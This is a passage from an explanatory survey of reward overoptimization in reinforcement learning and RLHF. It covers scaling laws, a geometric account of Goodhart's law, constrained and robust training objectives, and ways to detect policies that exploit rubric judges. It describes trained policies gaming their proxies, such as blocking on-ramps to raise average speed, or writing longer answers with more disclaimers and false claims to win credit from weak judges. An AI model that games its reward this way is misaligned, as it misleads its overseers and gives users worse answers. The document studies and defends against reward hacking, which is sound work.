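| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
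| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks at 147 answers, but the curve is so flat near the top that 16 answers achieve 90% of the maximum. The flatness comes from the shape of the formula, which gives three quarters of the maximum gain at half the turning distance, whatever the coefficients. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore loses little by stopping somewhat short of it.

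For reinforcement learning, the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is at a distance of 2.72, with a gold score of 1.36. The score then declines more gently than under best-of-n. At twice the peak distance, the formula predicts that 61% of the peak gain remains, while under best-of-n none does. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

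Reinforcement learning also moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n does for the same gain. Best-of-n searches only near the starting policy, while each reinforcement learning step builds on the last. The same divergence therefore means something different under each method, and the paper warns against using it to compare them. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

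With larger proxy reward models, the gold score's curve bent downwards less. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters had less to gain than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A penalty on divergence, which is part of the standard training objective, acted like early stopping. The policy stopped at an earlier point on the same curve, and the curve was no higher, though the researchers suspected that this result depended on their training settings.

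Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the decline, since they only slow the goal's improvement. The researchers attribute most of the decline to extremal effects, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. They did not test this against other explanations, such as heavy-tailed error.

### Later tests and repeated training

These coefficients describe models from 2022, but the same rise and fall has appeared since, as in the 2026 runs that trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics. In experiments from 2025, *Correlated Proxies* used a large reward model as the goal and a smaller one as the proxy. Training on the proxy without any restraint lowered the goal score from 16.4 to 9.2. The researchers found that a policy could also hack the large model under enough pressure, so they did not train one directly on it for comparison. A gold score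 can therefore have its own turning point, beyond which it no longer represents human judgement.

One response is to collect fresh feedback during training and fit a new reward model to the policy's current answers. *Scaling Laws* derives a prediction for this. If k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k, and the coefficients stay the same in each round, the total gain is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

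With α at 1 and β at 0.5, a single run that covers a distance of 7.4 ends with no gain. Four rounds covering the same total distance would gain 5.1, almost four times the peak of the single run. But the formula cannot hold in general, since it predicts unlimited gains as the rounds get shorter. It also assumes that distances add up from round to round and that each new reward model is as reliable on the new answers as the first was on the old ones. The second assumption is more doubtful, because people may find a trained policy's mistakes harder to spot. New rounds also do not reduce the loss that α captures, such as selection for random error.

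### Why the goal turns at a boundary

The 2022 formulas describe the curve without deriving it from anything. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain it geometrically for environments with a finite number of states and actions. They represent each policy by its *occupancy measure* η, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected total reward is then a plain sum,

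$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\eta^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

and each policy is a point whose coordinates are these frequencies. The points for all possible policies fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat sides, and each of its corners is a policy that never acts at random. A reward is a direction in this space, the one in which the total rises fastest.

Suppose that a simplified support desk faces only one kind of ticket and can send one of three replies.

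| Reply | Proxy reward | Value for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Stock answer | 10 | 4 |
| Full answer | 8 | 10 |
| Holding message | 0 | 1 |

A policy is a mix of the three replies, so the polytope is a triangle. Training starts in the middle and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Position | Stock / full / holding (%) | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, in the middle | 33 / 33 / 33 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
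| Edge of the triangle | 56 / 44 / 0 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Corner | 100 / 0 / 0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

At first, the desk replaces holding messages with real answers, which improves both the proxy and the goal. Once no holding messages are left, the desk can raise the proxy further only by replacing full answers with stock ones, so the goal falls. This happens because the desk has run out of changes that improve both, even though neither reward has changed.

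Karwowski and colleagues measure the disagreement between two rewards by the angle between their directions within the polytope. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies identically. If it is below 90 degrees and training starts in the interior, the first stretch of training must improve the goal. The goal can fall along a boundary only if this angle is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and the line perpendicular to that boundary. In the example, the first angle is about 52 degrees and the second is 11 degrees.

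A larger problem has many boundaries, and the path turns at each one it meets. After each turn, the proxy gains no more per unit of distance than before. The smaller that gain is, the more easily a slightly different goal can fall while the proxy rises, so the risk grows with optimisation pressure. This explanation assumes that training follows the steepest route, but real algorithms do so only approximately.

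### How often the goal fell, and the price of stopping early

To see how common the decline is, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments, including grids, trees and networks of random transitions. For each one they drew two random rewards, used the first as the goal, and mixed in the second in varying proportions to create ten proxies. They then trained on each proxy at increasing optimization pressure. In 19.3% of the 30,400 resulting data points, performance on the goal peaked and then dropped.

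That figure counts even slight drops, and small drops were far more common than large ones. It also depends on the random blending, whereas people who design a proxy for a real task don't choose it at random. The figure is more useful as evidence that decline is neither rare nor inevitable than as an estimate for any actual system. In further tests, proxies at a wider angle from the goal produced larger drops and earlier peaks, as the geometry predicts. But the angle explained only about 8% of the variation in the size of the drop, and the number of states made no significant difference.

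The geometry also yields a stopping rule. Suppose that the designers don't know the goal but are confident that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy. They should stop at the first step where

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert$$

The left side is the proxy's gain per unit of distance. On the right, ‖MR‖ is the rate at which the proxy rises in the interior, where nothing blocks the steepest route. Below the threshold, at least one goal within the angle θ would get worse. In the triangle, the proxy rises at a rate of 7.5 in the interior and 1.4 along the edge. An angle of 52 degrees gives a threshold of 5.9, so the desk stops at the edge and keeps the goal at 6.7. The paper's pseudocode reverses the comparison, so implementations should use this inequality instead.

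The rule can also stop a run that is still improving the goal. If the replies were actually worth 8, 7 and 1, the goal would be only 3 degrees from the proxy, and its value would rise from 7.6 at the edge to 8.0 at the corner. Designers who knew only that the angle was at most 52 degrees would still stop at the edge and miss the gain of 0.4.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The loss was largest in a grid with a cliff along one side. In the random networks, half the runs lost 0.1% or less, and a minority of runs with large losses accounted for most of the average. Karwowski and colleagues also fitted a line to the runs in which the goal would have dropped. According to that line, stopping early saved more reward than it lost only when the drop would have exceeded about a fifth of the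 range between the worst and best policies. The rule therefore suits systems where a decline would be intolerable better than those where it would only be wasteful.

If the designers set the angle θ too high, the rule remains safe but stops sooner than necessary. If they set it too low, the goal can in the worst case fall as far as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward. They also describe a version where the designers gather better information about the goal, correct the proxy and continue instead of stopping. This version provably reaches the best policy if the corrections eventually remove all error.

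### A turning point for two components

Each component of an objective vector can stop being useful at a different level. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied this with two rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to continue conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of written dialogues between people. The first reward was METEOR, which compares the wording of the model's reply with the real next line, allowing for synonyms. The second used a classifier to check whether the reply had the same intent as the real line, such as asking a question or giving information.

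They first trained on each reward alone five times while tracking a separate evaluation score. With either reward, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They then plotted the evaluation scores from all these runs against both rewards and fitted a surface to the points. The surface peaked at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. This joint turning point differed from the turning points they had found for each reward separately.

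Testing how far to push each score separately can give the wrong targets for pushing them together. Suppose a goal equals 10 − (x − 5)² − (y − 5)², so it is highest when scores x and y are both 5. Both scores start at 0, and training on either one alone raises the other by 0.4 for every point gained. When a developer trains on x alone, the goal peaks at an x of about 6.03 and a y of about 2.4, because raising x past 5 also brings y closer to 5. Training on y alone gives the same peak for y. A developer who combined these findings would aim for 6.03 on both scores, where the goal is about 7.9 instead of 10. If training on one score had left the other unchanged, each run would have peaked at 5, the correct target for both.

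Once they had the thresholds, Moskovitz and colleagues replaced the fixed weights with ones that change during training. In their most successful version, the policy stays as close as possible to the original model on condition that each component sits exactly at its threshold. With v for the current level of a component and θ now standing for its threshold, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\xi}\; -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}}) + \sum_i \xi_i\,(v_i-\theta_i)$$

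where each weight ξ, a *Lagrange multiplier*, adjusts in proportion to θ − v. When intent is at 0.40 and its threshold is 0.48, its weight grows and training pushes intent up. If intent overshoots to 0.52, the weight shrinks and can become negative, in which case training pushes intent back down. A floor does only half of this, since it ignores everything above the required level.

This version had the highest final evaluation score. A version that used the thresholds only as floors came close, but it let intent drift past its threshold. A third, which maximised the weighted sum and treated the thresholds as ceilings, did worse, and its weights were prone to large swings. The comparison with fixed weights was reasonably fair because ordinary training got ten preliminary runs to find good weights, as many as the constrained methods used to find their thresholds. When the researchers trained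 three times as long, the method with learned weights also held up better than ordinary training, whose best weights depended on when training stopped.

Setting both thresholds 10% lower gave faster early progress but a lower final score, and setting both 10% higher pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. The joint thresholds also performed better than the separately estimated ones. To avoid many preliminary runs, Moskovitz and colleagues tried a search method that adjusts the thresholds during a single run of double length. It performed well, although in one run it settled on a lower peak instead of the highest.

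The evaluation score is the weakest part of the evidence. It averages three measures of overlap with the reference text and three measures of variety, which Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge they chose to produce a turning point for both rewards, not to model what people prefer. The study therefore shows that learned weights can hold two components near a known joint peak, and that this helps when such a peak exists. It does not show that people like conversations most at any particular pair of scores, or that thresholds found on a model as small as GPT-2 would suit a larger one.

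The search is also unusually easy with only two components. The fitted surface was a degree-10 polynomial in two scores, which has 66 coefficients. A full degree-10 polynomial in ten scores would have 184,756, more than any developer could estimate from a few training runs. For a long rubric, developers would need a simpler description of how the components interact, and they would have to check that description too.

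### Staying where the correlation holds

Locating a peak requires measuring the goal repeatedly. *Correlated Proxies* proposes a less demanding method. It defines a proxy by its correlation with the goal under a base policy, and proposes keeping the optimized policy close enough to the base policy for that correlation to remain relevant.

One example is a simulated highway on which a few self-driving cars can influence the traffic around them. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. A policy trained on average speed learned to park its cars on the on-ramps, so that traffic already on the highway moved freely while everyone behind the parked cars waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on on-ramps, so the correlation was real but contained no information about that behaviour.

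The paper proves a lower bound on how much the goal must improve. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, Δ for the change from that policy and r for the correlation, it is

$$\Delta_{\text{goal}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies' occupancy measures. It averages the ratio of new to old frequency over the new policy's behaviour and subtracts 1. Suppose r is 0.8. If a policy gains 1 standard deviation on the proxy and its χ² is 1.56, the goal must improve by at least 0.31. If the proxy gain then reaches 2 standard deviations but χ² rises to 16, the bound falls to −0.5, and the goal may have become worse.

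Training maximises the proxy minus a penalty of √(1 − r²) times the square root of χ², where r is the correlation between the proxy and the goal. The penalty shrinks slowly as the correlation rises, and at 0.9 it is still about half as large as at 0.5. A policy whose bound is above zero improves the goal, but the theorem does not guarantee that such a policy exists.

A KL penalty restrains rare behaviour much less than a χ² penalty does. Suppose drivers block the on-ramp in one situation in a thousand and the new policy does so half the time. The KL divergence is then 2.8 and χ² is about 250. If drivers blocked it in only one situation in ten thousand, KL would rise only to 3.9, while χ² would rise to about 2,500.

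The usual penalty also compares only the actions that the two policies choose in each situation, not the situations they reach. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy could give slightly less insulin each time, which looks like a minor change, and leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy, which compares the situations the policies reach, detects this. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two comparisons are equivalent. The table shows the goal's value after training with each penalty (higher is better).

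| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 |

Without a penalty, the true reward ended below its starting level every time. The occupancy penalty improved on the base policy in all four environments, although the difference between the penalties is small for traffic and very small for the language model. These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. A developer without the true reward would have to set the strength from an estimate of r and would probably do somewhat worse.

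### Training against the worst compatible goal

A known correlation still leaves many possible goals. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these goals is worst for it. They solve the inner problem exactly, so the policy can maximise

$$r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

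The first term is the part of the goal that moves with the proxy. The rest of the goal could be anything uncorrelated with the proxy, and in the worst case it is lowest exactly where the policy has increased its activity. The second term is the resulting loss. It subtracts the squared proxy gain from χ² because part of the departure raised the proxy, and that part cannot lower the rest of the goal.

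For the policy with a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1.56, this guarantees an improvement of 0.35, compared with 0.31 from the earlier bound. The guarantee fails if the policy does anything the reference policy never does, because the correlation puts no limit on the goal there and the worst case is arbitrarily bad. Both methods estimate the frequency ratios with a neural network, and Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method had trained this network too little. Training it more reduced the time policies spent in unfamiliar situations, even with the earlier objective.

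A second version is closer to an objective vector. It assumes that the goal is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, smooth acceleration and the distance between cars, but that the weights are unknown. It trains the policy against the worst weights that fit the correlation, and designers can use these weights to see which features the policy is most likely to sacrifice. The assumption narrows the set of possible goals, so the policy can be less cautious.

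The general version had the best worst-case results across the experiments, and the version with known features did best when the worst case was restricted to those features. This is partly expected, because each method did best on the quantity it optimised. On the true rewards, Liu and colleagues claim only that their policies remain competitive. A more telling test added features that were missing in training, such as the political cost of pandemic restrictions. The general version's results barely worsened, while the version with known features lost much of its advantage. Accounting for uncertainty about the weights therefore does not replace accounting for dimensions that may have been left out.

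Liu and colleagues had no principled way to choose the assumed correlation r. They tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This method avoids using the true reward, but the r it selects may differ from the actual correlation. If the actual correlation is lower, the guarantee no longer applies.

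### What developers must know in advance

| Method | Needed in advance | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the peak of a fitted curve | Measurements of the goal at several distances, for the same kind of model and reward | Training stops too early or too late |
| Stop by the angle rule | An upper limit on the angle between proxy and goal, and the policy's occupancy measure | Too high a limit wastes reward, and too low a limit allows a decline |
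| Hold each component at its threshold | Measurements of the goal across combinations of component scores | Components settle below or beyond their useful levels |
| Penalise distance from a base policy | An acceptable base policy and its proxy–goal correlation | Too high an estimate makes the penalty too weak |
| Train against the worst compatible goal | The same, plus the relevant features if the goal is a weighted sum | Too high an estimate or a missing feature voids the guarantee |

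The fitted curve and the component thresholds need some runs to go past the turning point so that researchers can see the decline. Such runs are acceptable for draft replies that nobody sends but not for insulin doses given to patients. The angle rule avoids them, but its limit has to hold for all policies, including ones nobody has observed. Other approaches look for a stopping signal in independent judges or in the policy's own probabilities.

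The correlation is the easiest of these quantities to estimate, because it depends only on how the base policy ordinarily behaves. The support desk could score 100 tickets handled by its current policy and compare the scores with whether each problem was still solved after 30 days. If the sample correlation were 0.5, the true one would probably lie between about 0.34 and 0.63. The penalty in *Correlated Proxies* falls only from 0.94 to 0.77 over this range. In the robust version, the weight on departure relative to the proxy's gain is √(1 − r²)/r, which falls from 2.8 to 1.2, so a larger sample is needed to set it sensibly. Neither calculation allows for faults in the 30-day figure itself.

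## Comparing the score with an independent reference

When developers can't predict where performance on the goal will start to decline, they can watch for the decline during training. They save a copy of the policy, called a *checkpoint*, at regular intervals and have each checkpoint answer the same prompts. They score every answer twice, once with the measure that guides training and once with a reference measure that training never uses. They then plot the two sets of scores as curves and look for the point where the curves separate.

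The reference is often too expensive to train on. The gold judge that Yang and colleagues used cost 20 times as much as their training judge for the same amount of text, so they ran it only every 20 training steps, on a fixed set of prompts. The cheaper judge graded every answer in training.

In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) rewarded a policy only for the number of words it wrote. Every 500 steps, they scored its answers to 805 prompts with a large reward model, which served as the reference. The reference score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell, while the answers kept getting longer. When Kim and Seo multiplied length by measures of non-repetition and relevance to the question, both this combined reward and the reference score rose. An earlier study had found that rewarding length worked well, but it trained for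 at most 400 steps. Kim and Seo suggest that its training ended too early to show the decline.

### Reading the two curves

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus the judge's biases plus noise. We can write the training score P and the reference score R in this way and subtract one from the other:

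$$P - R = (G + B_P + \varepsilon_P) - (G + B_R + \varepsilon_R) = (B_P - B_R) + (\varepsilon_P - \varepsilon_R)$$

Subtracting one curve from the other cancels the true value G, so apart from noise the gap measures only the difference between the two judges' biases. If both judges give ten extra points for long answers, the gap is zero and both scores are ten points too high.

| Reference score while the training score rises | Simplest reading | Other possible causes |
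|---|---|---|
| Rises | The policy is improving | Both measures reward the same fault or omit the same part of the goal |
| Stays flat | Further training no longer helps | The reference is too coarse to register the gains, or gains on some prompts cancel losses on others |
| Falls | The policy is getting worse | The reference judge makes different errors on the new answers |

A falling reference score is the strongest of these signs. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias would shift a judge's whole curve up or down but could not bend it downwards. They therefore look at whether the curves diverge and do not interpret the size of the gap. They acknowledge that this argument fails if the gold judge's errors change with the policy. For example, a judge that penalizes long answers more than people do would produce a falling curve as answers grew longer, even if people found them just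 as good.

A gap that widens while both curves rise is weaker evidence of gaming. Suppose the share of criteria that a policy meets rises from 20% to 40%, and the training judge measures this perfectly. A reference judge that misses 30% of the met criteria would give scores of 14% and then 28%. The gap doubles from 6 to 12 points, although there is no gaming and neither judge has changed.

### A panel of three judges

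In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three language models as the reference: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Using models from three different companies reduces dependence on any one judge but doesn't make their errors independent. The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers as the training judge, so any difference between the two rewards comes from the judging.

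They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. In each domain they trained the model once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, with all other settings the same. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria when both graded the untrained model's answers. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both domains. It is much more expensive to run, which is partly why developers often use weak judges.

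With the weak judge, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two rewards stayed close together.

### The exploitation rate

Rising training reward can include both real improvement and mistakes in the policy's favour. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues look at the criteria for which the policy has only just started to get credit, and ask how many of those the panel rejects. They compare checkpoints that are 25 training steps apart. N is 1 if the training judge accepts a criterion now but rejected it at the previous checkpoint. J is 1 if all three panel judges reject it now. With w for the criterion's weight, the *exploitation rate* is

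$$\text{Exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

where the sums run over all criteria of all test prompts. The following rubric, invented for illustration, has five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, before → now | Panel judges who accept it now | Newly credited weight | Of which incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | No → yes | 0 of 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | No → yes | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
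| 3 | 2 | No → yes | 1 of 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | Yes → yes | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 5 | 6 | No → no | 0 of 3 | – | – |

The training reward has risen from 4/20 to 14/20, and the exploitation rate is 50% (5/10). Criterion 3 doesn't count as incorrect because one panel judge accepted it. If a majority of the panel were enough to mark it incorrect, the rate would be 70%. Criterion 4 doesn't count at all because the training judge was already making that mistake at the previous checkpoint.

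Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the rate on 300 test prompts in each domain.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly credited weight was for criteria that every panel judge rejected. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the run with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the panel's reward was higher, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

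The rate can rise even if the policy gets no better at exploiting the judge. Suppose every checkpoint has 40 incorrect new credits, while the number of correct ones drops from 60 to 20 because the policy has run out of easy improvements. The rate then rises from 40% to 67%.

Randomness in the judge's verdicts can also inflate the rate. Suppose the policy has stopped changing and meets 300 of 1,000 equally weighted criteria. Each time it grades, the judge randomly accepts 95% of the met criteria and 10% of the unmet ones. Between one checkpoint and the next, about 14 met criteria and 63 unmet ones will switch from rejected to accepted. The rate is then 82%, because 63 of the 77 newly accepted criteria are unmet. This effect clearly didn't dominate the runs with the strong judge, where the rate never exceeded 28%, but it may explain part of the high plateau with the weak judge. An analyst could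 estimate the effect by generating new answers from one checkpoint and scoring them as though they came from the next.

### A check against HealthBench

The panel's reward depends on the same rubrics as the training reward, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. They used a different judge, GPT-4.1, and the same 1,000 conversations for each checkpoint. The table gives scores out of 100.

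| Training step | Weak judge: panel's reward | Weak judge: HealthBench | Strong judge: HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 33.2 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 250 | 37.9 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| 350 | 37.9 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then declined. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the policy lost 25% of its gain, but the scores they list imply a loss of 19%. With the strong judge, the policy kept nearly all of its gain. Both policies still ended above the untrained model, so on this measure the weak judge produced a smaller improvement. However, HealthBench is also a set of rubrics, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* the coverage part of its score rose while appropriateness collapsed.

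### Three families of mistakes

To find out how policies exploited the judges, Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 incorrect credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and described why the training judge was wrong, and a smaller model sorted these descriptions into categories.

In the largest group, 36% of cases, the judge accepts an answer that meets only part of a criterion. If a criterion requires the answer to recommend both rest and fluids, the judge may accept an answer that recommends only rest. In another 35%, the judge credits the answer with something it didn't say. An answer might mention that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, and the judge credits it with telling the patient to stop taking ibuprofen. In the remaining 29%, the judge matches the answer to the criterion too loosely. One medical criterion requires the answer to state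 that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, but a loose judge might accept any remark about changes in the blood.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the mistakes come from the task of checking rubrics rather than from one model's blind spots. This is less certain because the same two models described and sorted all the mistakes, and their own habits could have made the proportions look alike.

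A criterion with several requirements would be easier to judge if it were split into separate criteria. Developers would then have to group the parts when they calculate the reward, as ProRubric does, to prevent success on one part from making up for failure on another.

### Judging with and without the rubric

Even a perfect judge would reward the wrong answers if the rubric described quality badly. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel of three models compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's without the rubric. The panel rated both from 1 to 7 on general qualities.

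The two comparisons detect different faults. If the panel uses the same rubric as the training judge and rejects credits that the judge gave, the fault is in the judge. If the panel favours the trained policy when it uses the rubric but favours the original model when it doesn't, the fault is in the rubric.

The panel preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On 432 of the 500 prompts, a majority of the panel chose a winner both with and without the rubric. On 304 of these, or 70%, the majority chose the trained policy when using the rubric and the original model when not using it. The reverse happened on 8. The table gives the average ratings without the rubric.

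| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Original, HealthBench prompts | Trained, HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Only completeness clearly improved. Training with a stronger judge made the drop in overall rating smaller but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

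Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining decline to an imbalance in the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, carry 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the absence of errors or other faults carry 8.6%. This imbalance is hard to avoid because rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include but not all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its score on the criteria for safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

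The answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. To see how these changes relate, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each prompt only with itself at different checkpoints. Pooling all the prompts would have hidden the relationship, because difficult prompts have both low rubric scores and many errors. Within prompts, meeting more of the criteria for included content correlated with longer answers (0.53) and more false claims (0.20), but not with a higher share of false claims (−0.01). One simple explanation is that the policy makes more claims, each about as likely to be wrong as before. The correlations don't prove that the rubric caused the change, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing this by adding criteria against specific faults.

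The judges without the rubric still had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The second instruction nearly describes the trained policy's main fault, so it may account for some of the reversal. A panel given only the question and the two answers would give a cleaner comparison, and physicians choosing between the same pairs would give a better one still.

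### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Three frontier judges are expensive to run on every criterion at each checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no judge. At each checkpoint, they show the policy the rubric along with the prompt and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer in two situations, with the rubric in view and with the prompt alone. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), the gap is

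$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\left[\ell_{\text{prompt only}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right]$$

The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in its context. If an answer's average log-probability per token is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.4, and a typical token is about 1.5 times as probable with the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's writing without the rubric becomes more like its writing with it.

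In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Such high correlations are partly to be expected, because any two quantities that mostly rise during training will correlate. In the medical run with the weak judge, for example, the number of training steps alone correlates with the panel's reward at about 0.77 across the ten checkpoints for which Mahmoud and colleagues list that reward.

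The timing of the gap's peak is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the weak judges' training reward kept rising until the end or close to it. For the three sizes of medical policy, a developer who stopped at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with between 0.45% and 1.81% for one who stopped at the training reward's peak. The difference is small because the panel's reward was almost flat by then.

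The method assumes that a policy that can see the rubric writes good answers throughout training. The panel's scores support this assumption. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel consistently scored answers written with the rubric between 75 and 83 out of 100, about twice the policy's highest score without it. Longer answers don't explain the signal, since answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

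However, the self-internalization gap can't reveal a bad rubric. In the runs with the strong judge, it kept closing until the final checkpoint, so a developer relying on it would continue training. Yet when the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the original model to these policies. The gap can therefore replace the panel's curve and takes fewer resources to measure, but neither captures what the rubric omits.

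### Outliers inside a reward model

When the training reward comes from a learned reward model, analysts can examine its internal representation of each answer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers. Training penalises the model for keeping information that doesn't help predict which answer people prefer. In this compressed space, answers that exploit the reward model tend to lie far from ordinary ones.

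Their detection method has four steps. They first compute the representations of answers from the policy before and after reinforcement learning. They then measure how far each new answer s lies from the average μ of the original ones, using the squared *Mahalanobis distance*,

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)$$

where Σ describes how the original answers vary. A departure counts for more in a direction in which the original answers barely vary. The third step calculates how often an original answer would lie at least this far out if the original answers followed a normal distribution, and marks the new answer as an outlier if the probability is below 1%. Finally, they report the share of outliers among all the new answers.

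With two uncorrelated dimensions, for example, the 1% limit is a squared distance of 9.2. An answer 2 standard deviations from the average in both dimensions has a squared distance of 8 and passes. An answer 3 standard deviations away in one dimension and 1 in the other has a squared distance of 10 and counts as an outlier. About 1% of answers would be outliers even if the policy had not changed, so only a share above 1% suggests that it has.

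Miao and colleagues tested the method on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. To check whether the outliers were cases of gaming, they had GPT-4 look for excessive caution, off-target replies and wordy or repetitive text. The answers GPT-4 identified lay far from the original ones across models and datasets.

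This evidence depends on GPT-4's labels, which cover only familiar kinds of gaming. The method also failed with an ordinary reward model, where outliers did not reliably match the answers GPT-4 had identified as gaming, so a developer would have to train the special reward model first. Even then, the method would detect only unusual answers. It might flag a policy that had learned to give much better answers than the original, and it would miss a trick that resembled normal answers.

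*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same reward model, checks more directly whether the compression helps. It used a larger reward model in place of people and tracked that model's score alongside the training score. With an ordinary reward model, the larger model's score eventually fell while the training score rose, but with the compressed model both scores kept rising, even when a quarter of the training comparisons were mislabeled.

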